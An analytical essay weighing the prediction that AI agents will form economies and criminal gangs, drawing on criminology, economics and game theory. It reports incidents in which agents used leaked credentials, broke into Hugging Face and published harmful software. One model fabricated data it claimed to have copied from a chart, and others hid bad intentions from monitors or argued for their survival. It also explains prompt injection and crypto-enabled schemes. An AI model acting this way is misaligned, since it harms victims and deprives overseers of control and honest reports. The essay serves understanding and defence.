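# Could AI agents form economies and criminal gangs?

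## What is the claim, and what would count as an agent economy or a gang?

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence model with tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Technology companies promote agents as a way to hand over tedious work like sorting email and booking travel. Some researchers expect agents to do much more as they improve. NPR's *Moltbook is the newest social media platform* (4 February 2026) reported on a week-old social network where AI agents post and people watch. In it, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, said of the agents, "They're going to start an economy. They're going to start, maybe, criminal gangs." He added, "I don't know if they're going to try to hack human computers, steal cryptocurrencies."

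He was therefore sure about the economy, unsure about the gangs and openly agnostic about hacking and theft. He gave no date, only the condition that the agents' capabilities keep improving. He also told NPR that "we cannot predict what they're going to do", which is slightly at odds with making a prediction. The two statements are consistent if the list gives examples of what an unpredictable system might do and only the economy is a firm prediction.

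It is unclear in later versions of the story who said what. In the radio report of 7 February, *A new social media platform creates buzz* (Ruwitch, 2026), the reporter raises hacking, credit cards and digital gangs in a question, and Yampolskiy's recorded words concern only independent decisions and the lack of supervision. Yampolskiy had spoken to the New York Post a few days before either report. *Wharton professor warns Moltbook creates shared fictional contexts for AI* (Çıtak, 2026) relayed those remarks, including "This will not end well" and a warning about "more capable socio‑technical agent swarms". He argued that agents could cause coordinated havoc without consciousness, malice or a common plan, provided they had tools that reach real systems. The remarks Çıtak relayed do not mention gangs or theft.

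Yampolskiy trained in computer security. His 2008 doctorate from the University at Buffalo was on detecting intruders in computer systems, and he founded a cybersecurity laboratory at Louisville. He is often credited with coining the term "AI safety" in 2011. He is also one of the most pessimistic people in the field, and in 2024 he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a hundred years at 99.9 per cent. The February prediction concerns events that people could observe and count, and it does not depend on that estimate. None of those events would require an AI smarter than a competent human criminal.

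The Moltbook posts that prompted his remarks were weaker evidence than they seemed, so the prediction needs other support. Posts about new religions and secret languages drew worldwide attention, but Li (2026), of Tsinghua University, found that the viral stories were overwhelmingly driven by people. Ethan Mollick, who researches AI at the Wharton School, told NPR that the models had learned from Reddit and science fiction how to play a crazy AI.

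### Four claims in one

Yampolskiy's sentences contain four claims, and any of them could turn out true while the others fail.

Agents might trade with one another lawfully, as when one company's agent buys weather data from another's. They might also form lasting illegal groups that pool what they take, without any market between them. An agent can hack alone and for reasons unrelated to money, such as reaching a file that its task seems to require. Agents might also steal cryptocurrency without hacking. An agent that already controls its user's funds could send them elsewhere, and one that writes persuasively could talk a stranger into paying.

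Evidence for one claim is therefore only weak evidence for the next. We can learn something about hacking from a break-in by one agent, but almost nothing about gangs. A busy marketplace of agents would confirm the part of the prediction Yampolskiy was most confident about, without making the criminal part more or less likely.

### What an agent can do

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Ordinary software gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes an action, such as opening a web page. The software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next action. This loop may run for a few steps or for many hours, until the model reports that it has finished or somebody stops it.

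What an agent can do depends mostly on its tools. With a browser, it can read pages, fill in forms, open accounts, place orders and hire people for odd jobs. A command line, the text window programmers use to control a computer, lets it install software, move or delete files, write and run programs, and connect to other machines. A payment account or cryptocurrency wallet lets it buy things, including more computing time for itself.

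OpenClaw, the free software behind many of the agents on Moltbook, combines several of these. It runs on the user's own machine. According to Fortune (2026), it can manage files there and connect to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal. AI Safety Newsletter's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* adds that it can handle finances, make purchases, research on the web and reconfigure itself. The agents also return to Moltbook every few hours and decide for themselves whether to post, so an agent may be active while its user is asleep. Pursuit's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* explains that agents of this kind can run programs on a computer but usually ask permission first. Users can often loosen that setting, and they are tempted to because an assistant that asks before every click saves little work.

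### How an agent can hold money

Banks have to identify their customers, and an AI agent has no identity documents. It can use a bank account only through a person or company that has opened one. Cryptocurrency protocols don't require identification, which is why cryptocurrency comes up so often in discussions of agents and crime.

A cryptocurrency exists as entries in a blockchain, a public record of payments of which many computers keep matching copies. The entries belong to addresses, which work roughly like account numbers. Spending from an address requires a digital signature made with a secret number called the private key. The computers check whether the signature is mathematically valid, but not who made it or whether the signer is human.

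A wallet is the software or device that holds the private key and signs with it. An agent can therefore have money just by having a short string of characters and a program that uses it. This also makes the money easy to lose, because anyone who copies the key can spend the funds and no bank can reverse the payment. An agent with broad access to its user's files might find a key the user left there, and could then take the user's money with a single payment.

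Some blockchains also hold smart contracts, programs that keep and move funds by fixed rules. Suppose one agent wants to buy data from another and neither trusts the other. The buyer can pay into a contract that releases the money once the buyer confirms delivery and returns it if no confirmation arrives by a set date. The agents need no court or bank for this, but a buyer who receives the data and never confirms would get both the data and the refund. Preventing that requires better-designed rules or a referee whom both sides accept.

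Most cryptocurrencies fluctuate in value, which makes them awkward for pricing anything. A stablecoin avoids this problem by tying its value to an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. Typically a company issues the coins, keeps reserves, and promises to redeem each coin for a dollar. That company can often freeze the coins at a particular address. An agent that keeps its earnings in stablecoins gets steady prices but depends on an issuer that is subject to courts and police. Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it, but an agent that holds it risks losing money when its price falls.

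### What counts as an agent economy

An agent economy is repeated exchange of goods, services or money between AI agents, with a means of payment and prices that the agents set or accept. The agents do not have to own what they sell, and they may make every trade on behalf of people.

Even so, these conditions exclude much of what gets called an agent economy. If an agent buys a train ticket from a railway's website, there is a price and a payment, but only one side of the deal is an agent. Agents inside one company that pass work to each other without charging for it are more like office colleagues than traders. Advertising isn't enough either. Çıtak reported that multiple agents on Moltbook were promoting cryptocoins, and Pursuit described swarms of bots there that skewed the voting to make money, much of it at people's prompting. To count as an economy, agents there would also have to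 buy things from each other.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues, 2025), written by a group mostly at Google DeepMind, gives a more detailed classification. It sorts agent economies by their origin and by how separate they are from the human economy. People may design an agent economy, or it may emerge without a plan. In an impermeable economy, agents inside a simulation might trade tokens that buy nothing outside it. In a permeable one, value flows both ways, so an agent can use what it earns from another agent to pay for a server or a human worker.

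Yampolskiy's phrase about agents that "start an economy" describes the emergent kind. Tomašev and colleagues expect something similar, a vast and highly permeable agent economy that emerges spontaneously if the current course continues. They are projecting from the spread of agents rather than measuring trade, but their view shows that the first part of Yampolskiy's prediction is not limited to people who expect catastrophe. They also see benefits, above all coordination on a scale that people have not managed. The dangers they list include systemic economic risk and worse inequality, both of which could arise without any crime.

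Permeability is the property most relevant to crime. Stolen tokens are worth little if they can buy nothing outside a sandbox. Once they can rent computers, they become useful to an agent with almost any goal, and to human thieves, who might want to rob the agents.

### What counts as a criminal gang

A criminal gang of agents is two or more agents that stay together, divide the work, pursue an illegal aim and can hold one another to the arrangement. Each condition excludes some cases that journalists might call a gang.

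Persistence rules out agents that work together on one task and then disband. Many agents carry nothing from one session to the next except what they have written down, so a lasting group would need stored notes, processes that keep running, or some other way for its members to find each other again. Division of labour rules out a thousand copies of an agent all doing the same thing to different targets. Members would need different roles, with perhaps one agent looking for victims and another moving the money. The illegal aim separates a gang from a business whose agents happen to break a rule.

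Enforcement is the hardest condition to meet and the easiest to overlook. A human gang cannot sue a member who steals the takings, so it relies on threats, family ties or reputation. Agents would need substitutes, and might exclude a cheat from later jobs or lock the proceeds in a smart contract that pays only when every member has done its part.

Requiring enforcement distinguishes a gang from a group of copies of one model that all share one goal. Such a group may have nobody to discipline, so one can object that the requirement is wrongly carried over from human gangs. The difference would also matter little to a victim. But the group is better understood as one offender working through many processes, and it calls for a different response. People who want to stop it have to deal with the shared goal, whereas they could break up a gang of agents with separate interests by setting its members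 against each other.

The 2000 United Nations convention against transnational organised crime defines an organised criminal group differently, as a structured group of three or more persons that exists for a period of time and acts in concert to commit serious crimes for financial or other material benefit. This definition requires persistence and an illegal aim but not enforcement, and the word "persons" excludes AI agents. The requirement of material benefit could also exclude agents that broke the law together to score well on a test.

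Coordination alone falls well short of an economy or a gang. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) describes runaway bots getting onto the internet over the summer and, in at least one case, coordinating there. In February, no one could point to an example of this. To call such a group a gang, we would still need to know how long it lasted, who did what, and what happened to a member that stopped cooperating.

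### Who chose the crime

The same theft can happen in very different ways, depending on what people asked for. In a human-directed crime, a person intends the crime and an agent, which needs no aims of its own, helps carry it out. For example, an agent sends false invoices to five hundred companies because a fraudster told it to.

An unordered crime is an illegal act that an agent chooses as a means to a goal, without any person asking for it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) gives the example of an agent that receives some cryptocurrency, is told to increase its holdings, and launches a pyramid scheme run by a smart contract. Both the instruction and the goal are lawful. Yampolskiy's advice to think of agents as animals fits this case best, because a dog can bite someone without its owner ordering it to.

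An ownerless agent runs without any person or company controlling it. For example, a trading agent might pay for its own server from its earnings and keep running after the company that built it has closed and lost the passwords. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* extends its pyramid scheme example to an agent that runs on a decentralised network, where in principle no one could take down the agent or the contract, and there would be no clear way to confiscate the funds or prosecute anyone.

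Being ownerless concerns who controls an agent, not whether it commits crimes, so these cases don't form a scale of rising autonomy. An ownerless agent might do nothing illegal. Its founder might also have set it up to defraud people and then given up the ability to stop it, in which case a human still intended the crime.

The line between directed and unordered crime is also blurred. A commenter on *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described two ways an agent could come to commit a crime. In one, a person gives a vague instruction, such as finding a way to get more bitcoin into an account, and the agent arrives at an illegal plan, possibly hiring people to help. In the other, the agent acts on its own because money and power are useful for almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. The commenter thought the vague instruction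 was more typical, and someone who replied agreed. Nobody orders the crime in either case, but a person could give a vague instruction hoping for a crime, and the commenter noted that whoever writes such a prompt may want plausible deniability. Even a full record of the instructions might not show whether the user was careless or hoped for the crime.

In a 2021 criminology primer on AI and crime, Keith Hayward and Matthijs Maas had already distinguished crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. Crimes with AI correspond closely to human-directed crime. Crimes by AI cover both unordered crimes and whatever an ownerless agent does, so the category doesn't separate an agent that its user could quickly switch off from one that nobody can reach. The division into human-directed, unordered and ownerless makes that distinction but leaves out crimes against AI.

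That omission matters because an agent with a wallet is an attractive target. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants text where an agent will read it, to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions. If a shopping agent reads such text on a web page and sends its user's money to a stranger, the crime is both against an AI system and committed with one. It is also directed by a human, though not by the agent's user. The user, who sees an empty wallet and a record of payments that the agent signed, may think the agent stole the money on its own.

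## Why do some researchers expect agents to turn to crime?

The argument that AI systems would turn to crime is older than today's AI agents. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro considered a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. Unless its designers took special precautions, he wrote, it would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. The robot would do these things without being programmed to, because they would all help it win chess games.

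Four things must be true before such a robot becomes a successful thief:

1. Resources help with almost any goal.
2. Taking them illegally is sometimes the best way to get them.
3. Neither the robot's training nor its supervisors prevent the theft.
4. The robot can keep and use what it takes.

That resources help is close to a matter of logic. The rest depends on evidence about particular agents and the world they act in.

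### From useful resources to stolen ones

Omohundro assumed a system that ranks its possible actions by how well they serve its goal. If the goal is to win chess games, more computing power lets the system search deeper, and money buys computing power. The system also can't win games after someone switches it off. Actions that gain computing power or money, or that keep the system running, therefore rank highly, even though the goal doesn't include them.

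In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that many intelligent agents would probably pursue certain intermediate goals, because these make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations. Examples include acquiring resources, preserving themselves and keeping their final goals unchanged. This is called the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a more intelligent agent is not necessarily more moral.

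An agent that rents servers could easily turn to crime, because a hijacked server runs the same programs as a rented one. If the agent's goal includes nothing about the law, its only reason to rent is that stealing might get it into trouble.

But "theft would help" is a weaker claim than "theft is the best option". The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that people offend when they expect more from the crime than from spending their time lawfully. If we measure everything by how much it helps the agent's goal, theft comes out ahead when

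pR − (1 − p)F − k − M > W

Here R is the value of the loot, p the chance of success, F what the agent loses if it fails, k the resources the attempt uses, and W what lawful work would bring. M is any reluctance to break the law that developers have trained into the agent. Present agents need not make this calculation, and the formula only helps to show what the argument requires. Instrumental convergence establishes that R is above zero, but it doesn't settle the values of the other terms.

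Suppose a theft costs $50 to attempt and has a one in ten chance of bringing in $1,000, with no further cost if it fails. The agent would make an average profit of $50. Even an agent with no scruples would do better to take an honest job that pays $80, but if no job is available, it would do better to steal.

### Goals that end with the task

One objection is that instrumental convergence applies to agents with open-ended goals, which hardly anyone builds. Omohundro's chess robot always has another game to win, but people mostly give agents tasks that can be finished. Once an agent that has to book a flight for under $400 has the ticket, it gains nothing from a million dollars or from staying in operation.

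Some lawful instructions have no end point. If an investor tells an agent to increase a holding of cryptocurrency, more money always helps it meet that goal. Even a small task can give an agent a reason to take something minor. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Claude Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, needed an email account. It tried to use a payment company's credentials and looked for cryptocurrency so that it could buy a phone number to register with. When that failed, it used a disposable email service.

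That episode supports both sides. The agent sought money that nobody had told it to seek, as instrumental convergence predicts, but only as a step towards getting an email address, and it did not try to build up a reserve. Errands can therefore lead agents to commit crimes that nobody ordered without leading them to hoard money. A prediction that agents will accumulate stolen wealth needs evidence of longer-lasting goals.

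Yampolskiy thinks training gives models the goal of surviving. On the interview programme Triggernometry (2026), he argued that developers delete or retrain models that fail their tests, so the models that remain are those that want to survive. Developers do select models this way, but they are selecting for passing tests, which doesn't require a wish to survive. A model could pass because it behaves well, or because it recognises tests and behaves well only during them.

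### Why not earn the money?

An agent skilled enough to rob a company could presumably sell that company programming work instead. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Bill Marino and Ari Juels describe an agent called Terminal of Truths that made money easily. Its wallet held a token named $GOAT, which it promoted until the holding was worth more than a million dollars. Promoting a token is also less likely than theft to attract investigators.

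One reply is that an agent may have little to lose if it is caught. Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that in the incidents they studied, the consequences of the agent's conduct fell on developers, their partners and victims, not on the agent. Prison and disgrace don't deter software. Shutdown might matter to an agent with unfinished work, but an agent on a short errand would lose little. An ownerless agent would also find honest work harder, because it cannot open a bank account or sign a contract in its own name.

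The more important reason is that agents may have no lawful way to reach their goals. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1938 that when a society stresses a goal more strongly than the legitimate ways of reaching it, some people find their own ways, which he called innovation. Richard Cloward and Lloyd Ohlin added in 1960 that these innovators need access to illegitimate means. A forger, for example, needs a printing press. Lemieux and Abouzeid of Georgetown University treat the two ideas as one family of theory. They applied it and ten other families to 18 incidents that became public between February and September 2026.

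In one case, an internal model at OpenAI had to find earnings figures for a county, but ordinary retrieval failed. The model tried disposable email addresses, then searched a code-sharing site for leaked access keys and logged in with one, but still got no data. It then reported nine values and claimed to have copied them from a chart. The model had a harmless goal and no money to gain, and it used someone else's key only after the permitted route had failed.

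Lemieux and Abouzeid judge that Cloward and Ohlin's idea fits the incidents, because illegitimate means were within reach each time, but that Merton's fits only partly. Reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the signals that developers use to score it, explains the nine invented values at least as well. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, faulty instructions left some agents with no permitted solution, but other agents broke the rules in the same way with correct instructions. The 18 incidents also don't show how often a blocked agent turns to illegal means, because agents that met an obstacle and gave up rarely make the news. A better test would give agents matched tasks, some blocked and some feasible, under the same safeguards.

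Theories of crime that depend on emotion fit AI agents least well. One influential account describes human offenders as impulsive and short-sighted, but the agents in Anthropic's incidents kept working for 10 to 34 hours. Lemieux and Abouzeid call the systems deviant rather than criminal because crime implies intent, which they do not attribute to machines.

### Training agents to refuse

Developers train models to refuse criminal requests, and an agent trained this way might also reject a crime that comes up in its own planning. There is some evidence for this. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, some agents that read about the attack on a shared message board called it unethical and declined to help. Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.7 attacked far less often when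 researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorised. When the company reran its own incidents, newer models acted harmfully in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

Thirty per cent is still high, but it is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the reruns recreated situations that had already gone wrong and the original incidents took place without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its products. The behaviour of the agents that joined the Hugging Face attack is harder to dismiss. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that some of these agents took part after writing in their own reasoning that the activity was outside their task.

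Punishing bad behaviour in training can also lead a model to hide it. In one experiment, researchers penalised a model for expressing bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model learned to leave the intentions out and went on misbehaving. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who cite the experiment, compare this to offenders who respond to punishment by changing how they offend. In the formula, M is above zero for current models, but it varies with the model and the situation, so researchers have to measure it each time.

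### Yampolskiy's case against control

Yampolskiy believes that no amount of training or supervision will be enough. He argues this in his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), which draws on years of papers about each of the three properties in the title.

His argument about prediction uses chess as an example. He said on Triggernometry that he can foresee that a stronger player will beat him but cannot name the moves, because if he could, he would play at that level himself. His argument about explanation concerns the inside of a model, which is an enormous table of numbers. In an interview recorded on 1 September 2026 for the podcast The Great Simplification, he said researchers may find one part of the network that responds to faces without learning how the whole network reaches a decision.

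He then combines the two. Someone who tests a flight-booking program knows what to check, such as whether the plane leaves before the traveller has to arrive, but nobody can list in advance the dangerous outputs of a system that does new physics. He compares lasting control to a perpetual motion machine, because the control would have to work without a single failure, no matter how capable the system became or who attacked it.

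Such a strict standard is hard to meet when agents complete many tasks. If agents broke the law in only one task in a million and completed ten million tasks a day, they would commit about ten offences a day on average. If the tasks were independent, the chance of a day without any offence would be about one in 22,000. Agents are therefore likely to commit an occasional crime that nobody ordered, even if they are much better behaved than people and are not superintelligent.

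Ten scattered offences do not amount to a gang, and unpredictability gives no reason to expect one kind of behaviour over another. The chess example works because everyone knows that the stronger player is trying to win. To predict that an unpredictable agent will steal, we need to know something about its goals, so the prediction still depends on an argument such as instrumental convergence. The comparison with perpetual motion also overstates the support for Yampolskiy's conclusion. Physicists reject such machines because of laws that experiments have confirmed many times, while his conclusion concerns systems that nobody has yet built.

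Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that the Hugging Face break-in confirmed his 2012 paper, in which he predicted that AI would escape from confinement. He described thousands of agents working together for four months, but Lemieux and Abouzeid put the number at roughly 1,200 on the message board and about 700 in the attack. The agents did escape. But no monitor was reading their reasoning at the time, and OpenAI reports that its current monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. If that is right, the incident is evidence that a leading company controlled its agents badly. That is worrying, but it doesn't show that control was impossible.

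### What cryptocurrency changes

An agent that steals money also has to keep it, and Marino and Juels argue that four properties of blockchains make this easier with cryptocurrency than with ordinary money.

The first property, which they call sovereignty, is that no bank stands between payer and payee, so there is no obvious place to stop a payment. Immutability means that nobody can normally reverse a payment or alter a smart contract once the network has recorded it. Pseudonymity means that the public record shows addresses instead of names, which hides who the owner is and whether the owner is human. Finally, transactions can be trustless, which means that strangers can deal safely through a smart contract, including criminals who would otherwise worry that an accomplice might not pay.

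Marino and Juels give the example of an agent that increases its holdings by launching a pyramid scheme, run by a contract on a blockchain. Even if someone shuts down the agent, the contract stays there and can go on collecting from new victims. If investigators cannot connect the contract with the agent, they cannot stop the agent from launching another. Marino and Juels then imagine the agent spending its takings on a second contract, which promises a reward for a violent crime. Someone could claim the reward without learning that software had offered it.

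The researchers concede several weaknesses in their argument. Spending cryptocurrency on rent or groceries usually requires going through an exchange, and many exchanges check identities. Blockchains hide users' names, but their public transaction records also help investigators. Users of Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, have reversed past transactions at least once. Stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, which seems to contradict the paper's claim that blockchain accounts can never be frozen.

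Cryptocurrency could also help an agent commit crimes, but it doesn't explain why an agent would want to. Human criminals have had it for more than a decade, and most people with a wallet do not set up pyramid schemes. Marino and Juels argue that the motive could come from instrumental convergence and reward hacking, since money is a shortcut to so many objectives. If they are right, the open question is how much an agent can buy without passing an identity check. Otherwise, an agent with a wallet is a risk mainly because it makes mistakes or because people misuse it.

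### How groups of agents could go wrong

All of this could apply to one agent acting alone. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Gian Maria Campedelli (2025), a researcher at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Italy, asks what happens when agents influence each other. He wants criminologists to stop treating AI only as a tool that people use. He distinguishes deviant behaviour, which departs from what people expect of a system, from behaviour that is unlawful or, more narrowly, criminal. Two agents that distort prices in an online market might be deviant without breaking any law.

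Campedelli's taxonomy has two parts. In maliciously aligned systems, people build the illegal aim into the agents. They might slip a single bad agent into an honest network, or assemble a team for fraud in which one agent looks for susceptible people on social media, another befriends them, a third obtains their credentials and a fourth moves the money. In unplanned emergent deviance, each agent is acceptable by itself, but their interaction causes harm. He imagines investment assistants that learn from each other how to exploit loopholes with their clients' money.

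Emergent deviance is the same possibility that Yampolskiy raised when he said that coordinated havoc requires no consciousness, malice or common plan. It has happened with much simpler software. In the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms that reacted to one another contributed to a sudden fall of about a trillion dollars. Nobody thinks they were conscious or had agreed on anything. But they stole nothing and formed no lasting group, so the crash supports Yampolskiy's claim about havoc but not his suggestion about gangs. Campedelli's scheme covers only interactions, so it leaves out an agent that chooses a crime without any influence from others.

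Campedelli ends by asking whether machines will simply mimic people, whether theories of human crime will be enough to explain their behavior, which crimes will change first, and how policing will have to change. He expects fraud and cyberattacks to change first, because they can be committed without a body.

Criminologists have long held that people learn crime from those close to them, a theory that bears directly on gangs. Agents might imitate each other much faster, and without guilt. An article published by the Lifeboat Foundation makes a similar point about sites like Moltbook, where agents could tutor one another and share tools. Campedelli warns against taking the parallel too far, since machine learning is a statistical process quite unlike human upbringing. In the Hugging Face case, techniques did pass between agents on the message board, but Lemieux and Abouzeid note that copies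 of one model may react alike to the same material without learning anything from each other.

### Are the agents only playing a part?

Language models learn from human writing, which includes many crime stories and decades of science fiction about rebellious machines. When an agent on Moltbook talks about overthrowing its owners, it may be imitating these stories. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune that the site's conversations were "mostly performative", and Shaanan Cohney of the University of Melbourne, writing in Pursuit, called it "digital theatre". If they are right, talk of gangs reflects the training text and is very weak evidence of what agents will do.

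An article from Liverpool Hope University accepts that science fiction shapes what the agents write, but argues that the structures they built, such as systems of exchange and a "Molt Magna Carta", were new. This is unconvincing, because Li found that people were behind the most famous Moltbook stories, and a charter named after Magna Carta is what one would expect from a model trained on writing about human history.

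An agent that believes it is playing a role can still commit a real crime. In the exercise where it looked for money to buy a phone number, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but the harmful software it published ran on 15 real systems. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Anthropic first blamed the test setup, partly because of those remarks, and later concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards believing it was in a simulation. That belief may have been partly an excuse, since the model was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

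If role-play were the main cause, agents should offend mostly in situations that resemble a thriller, such as a hacking exercise. But a model used a leaked key while searching for county earnings figures. On three occasions in May and June 2026, agents doing similarly routine tasks probed public data providers for weaknesses after ordinary retrieval had failed. These cases are few, but they are the hardest to explain as role-play.

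Campedelli thinks it would be fairly good news if agents mimicked humans, because what we know about human offenders would then help us anticipate what agents do. But he doubts that the mimicry will last. Developers are running short of human writing and increasingly train models on text that other models produced, and he argues that repeated rounds of this will make the models' behaviour less like ours. He supports this claim with a mathematical illustration but has not measured the change in real models.

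## When would agents work together instead of alone?

An agent that is willing to steal may still have no use for accomplices, because finding and watching partners takes effort and any of them might run off with the takings. The economist Ronald Coase wrote about the lawful version of this problem in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). He asked why companies employ people instead of buying each piece of work from whoever offers the best price. He answered that markets are costly to use, because somebody has to search for suppliers, haggle and write contracts. A company does a job itself when that costs less than buying it.

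A smuggler who needs a forged passport can learn forgery, buy the passport from a forger, or bring a forger into the gang. An AI agent, unlike a human, can also start a copy of itself and give the job to the copy. Whether agents would form gangs depends largely on how well copying works compared with the other options.

### What people get from a gang

In an appendix to the *Task Force Report* (1967) of the President's Commission on Law Enforcement and Administration of Justice, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished organised criminal firms from the organised economy in which criminals of all kinds do business. A professional robber can work without a firm and still depend on the underworld market for information, recruits and buyers.

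Schelling gave several reasons why some criminal firms grow large. Specialists and equipment may only be worth paying for if the firm does a lot of business. A firm that gets rid of its competitors can raise its prices. Large firms also have a reason to limit damage that small ones ignore. Schelling's example in *Crime and Economics* is a hijacker who kills a truck driver to get rid of a witness. The hijacker benefits, but the public outrage and extra policing hurt the whole underworld, so a monopoly would want to forbid such killings. The same could apply to agents. If one agent's reckless theft made AI companies tighten their monitoring, it would hurt every other criminal agent, but only a large group would have much reason to prevent such thefts.

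Gangs also sell protection, often to people they are threatening themselves. In Miami, a syndicate supplied bookmakers with racing news by wire. The service cost less than 5 per cent of the bookmakers' net income, but the syndicate took about half of that income. Schelling concluded that its real business was extortion, with the police as its favourite means of intimidation. The bookmakers could hardly complain to the police, because their own work was illegal. Schelling defined organised crime in *What Is the Business of Organized Crime?* (1976) as a monopoly maintained through extortion. In an interview quoted by the blog Isegoria, he said that a group of car thieves may be organised, but that we don't call what they do organised crime. Such a group could still meet the four conditions for a gang, which do not require a monopoly.

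Monopolies of this kind seem less common in reality than in films. Peter Reuter (*Disorganized Crime*, 1983) and Jonathan Rubinstein studied bookmaking, loansharking and illegal lotteries in New York and found many small businesses that often did not last long. A group of bookmakers once tried to fix prices but failed because it could not find and coerce all its competitors.

Reuter explained why illegal businesses tend to stay small in the National Institute of Justice's *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (1985). They cannot enforce contracts in court, the police may seize their assets, and everyone involved risks arrest. Employees are especially dangerous to the boss because they can trade what they know for a lighter sentence. He can pay them more, frighten them or hire his relatives, but all of these have drawbacks or limits, so it is often safer to employ few people and tell them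 little. He also finds it hard to borrow, because he can't show a lender audited accounts and the business usually ends if he goes to prison. Reuter thought this lack of credit was possibly the most important limit on growth.

### How criminals come to trust each other

Criminals cannot advertise openly or ask a court to settle their disputes. Diego Gambetta's *Codes of the Underworld* (2009) is about how they deal with one another anyway, including the signals they use to recognise each other and to induce trust or fear. A signal that anyone can easily send is nearly useless, because the police can send it too. A passage from the book, reprinted in *Criminal ISO other criminals*, mentions dark glasses and the FBI agent Joseph Pistone, who infiltrated two New York Mafia families under the name Donnie Brasco.

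Reputation is less useful to criminals than to lawful businesses. *Criminals bond over violent acts*, from Canada's federal police, the RCMP, says that news about who is reliable spreads with difficulty in the underworld and is often wrong. Criminals can use shared secrets instead. If two people each know about a violent act by the other, either can punish a betrayal by going to the police. Washington Monthly's *How Violence Is a Source of Trust* (2013) compares this to Schelling's point that one of the most valuable rights in business is the right to be sued. Few people would sign a contract with a company that nobody could sue. Paolo Campana and Federico Varese tested the idea on two mafia-like groups and found that shared knowledge of violence predicted cooperation better than family ties did.

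Threatening to expose each other's secrets would probably work badly for agents. The threat only works if exposure would hurt, and an agent on a short task has little to lose. Agents could also learn almost nothing from another agent's claim to be a criminal, since an agent run by the police could say the same thing.

### What would an agent need a partner for?

Human gangs divide the work partly because skills take years to learn. Someone who can break into computers may not know how to launder money. Copies of a general-purpose model have much the same skills, so an agent has less reason to recruit a specialist. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent might still divide a long job, but it could use copies of itself instead of finding partners.

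An agent can't gain new access by copying itself. A thousand copies still have no passport, no hands, no bank account in their own name and no password that the original lacked. An agent therefore has most reason to deal with someone who already has these things, such as a person who can pass an identity check or an agent that works inside a company the first agent wants to rob.

Protection could become important if many ownerless agents traded with each other. Like the Miami bookmakers, they could not take a thief to court, and organised crime among humans tends to grow where the state is weak or absent. But extortion requires victims who can't easily leave. Agents that can move their money to a new address and restart on another machine would be hard to extort. An extortionist would need control of something the agents all depend on, such as the company that rents them computers. Schelling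 similarly argued that nobody could corner the market in cigarettes for minors, because every 21-year-old is a possible supplier. If any capable agent can offer an illegal service, a gang of agents would have the same difficulty cornering the market for it.

### When does cooperation last?

Game theory gives a condition under which two partners can keep cooperating without a court. Suppose two agents commit a series of thefts together. After each theft, each agent can either share the proceeds as agreed or cheat. If both share, each gets R. If only one cheats, the cheat gets T. If both cheat, each gets P. T is larger than R, and R is larger than P.

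Suppose also that each agent cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats in every later round. Let d be the weight an agent puts on the next round compared with this one, which is between 0 and 1. If both agents always cooperate, each receives

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d)

An agent that cheats now gets T once and P in every round after that, which is worth

T + dP/(1 − d)

Cooperation can last if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Rearranging gives

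d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

For example, let T be 18, R be 10 and P be 2. The condition is then d ≥ 8/16 = 0.5. An agent could put less weight on the next round because it is impatient, but a more basic reason is that its partner may no longer be there. If d is the chance that the partner still exists next round, agents that are reset with probability 0.6 have a d of only 0.4, which is too low. Cooperating would be worth about 16.7 to each of them and cheating about 19.3, so each does better by cheating.

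This makes gangs of forgetful agents look unlikely, but a lot depends on how long a round is. Two agents that deal with each other once a minute could be reset once a day on average and still have a d above 0.999. A reset doesn't have to end the partnership either. If an agent keeps its notes about who cheated it and the private key that proves who it is, its partner can treat the restarted agent as the same one.

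Cooperation is also harder to sustain when a partner can gain more by cheating. Suppose the partners normally earn 10 each, but one day one of them could run off with 100. It would keep cooperating only if d were at least 90/98, or about 0.92. A gang that lives on many small frauds is therefore more stable than one that occasionally holds a large sum in a wallet that any member can empty.

Passing the test doesn't mean agents will cooperate. If each expects the other to cheat, both do best by cheating, whatever the value of d. The model also assumes that partners notice cheating and know who did it.

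### What if the partner is a copy?

Copies that share a goal gain nothing by robbing each other, so they don't need to pass the test. Many of the problems that keep human criminal businesses small also disappear. A copy needs no extra pay to stay loyal, and it faces no prison sentence that it could shorten by informing on the others. Reuter mentions an undercover policeman who rose quickly in an illegal lottery because he could turn up on time at the right place. Copies could be reliable workers from the start, so one agent with copies might run a much larger operation than a human boss could.

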